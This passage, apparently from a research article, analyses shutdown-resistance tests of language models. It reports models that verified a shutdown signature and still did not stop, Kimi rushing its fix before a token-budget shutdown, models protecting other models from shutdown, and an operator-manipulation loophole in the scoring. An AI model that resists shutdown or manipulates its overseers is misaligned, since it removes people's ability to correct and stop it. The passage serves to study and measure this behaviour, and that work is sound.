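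The formal models leave out the problem shown in the last two columns of the table, which is how to tell genuine shutdown requests from planted ones. In the two-step model, the agent observes whether anyone has pressed the button and can't be mistaken about who pressed it. A language model receives a line of text that might come from its operator or from an attacker. Without a way to check the source, Gemini obeyed most requests, including most of the planted ones, while Qwen ignored all the planted requests and nearly half the genuine ones. A signature can help either model tell the two kinds of request apart, but a better shutdown utility wouldn't.

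Some models checked the signature, received confirmation and still didn't stop. This happened in 60.8% of the failures on developers' sessions, or a little under 1% of all the tests in that set. Some of these failures may be mistakes, because in 18.5% of the annotated failures on these sessions, the model agreed to stop, without asking for more time, but chose the option to postpone.

Another AI model sorted the failures by the reason each model gave. On the command-line tasks, 38.6% of the failures included doubts about whether the request was genuine, and 22.0% prioritized the task. On the software repairs, about half gave no reason. In one wording, the model was told that it had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text) and had to stop. Kimi treated this order as a deadline, writing that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. *ShutdownMod* cautions that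 the labels for these reasons don't establish a model's underlying motivation.

The timing of failures doesn't follow one pattern either. An agent that values only a finished task should often lose most from a shutdown when it has nearly finished. On the software repairs, the failure rate did rise, from 0.3% at the start of the recordings to 1.2% at the end. On the command-line tasks, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end.

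The tests have other limits. In the first two sets, the researchers blocked the commands that models proposed, so a reply agreeing to stop doesn't show that a running system would have stayed off. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would also get a perfect score. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Two other AI models estimated how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation, and their scores averaged 0.95 for the software repairs and 0.98 for the command-line tasks. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of ordinary use.

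Yang's 2026 paper *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes findings that models protected other models from shutdown, often without an explicit incentive. These findings are relevant to the fourth requirement, about subordinates and successors, although that requirement covers only agents that the original agent builds.

### Testing for utility maximisation and for a transformation

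None of these experiments shows that a model maximises expected utility. A stricter test would vary how much task value the model loses by resisting shutdown. In the errand with shutdown worth 1, a maximiser prevents a button press if doing so reduces the task's value by 3.5, but not by 3.6. Researchers could offer a model similar trades, with stated probabilities and points, and look for a sharp change in behaviour at the predicted value. They would also have to reword the instructions and move them around. If the change happened at a different value each time, a single utility function would describe the model poorly, even if the model often resisted shutdown.

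To test whether a transformation prevents resistance, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with the base reward and one with the transformed reward. The training would have to include shutdown requests, and the later tests would have to give the models chances to prevent a request as well as to disobey one. Hudson compared small agents in grids this way, but only prompted language models rather than training them. Cullen and colleagues trained language models, but their reward implements preferences between runs of the same length.

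At the rates in *ShutdownMod*, the comparison would also need about 4,700 independent runs of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in resistance from 1% to 0.5%.
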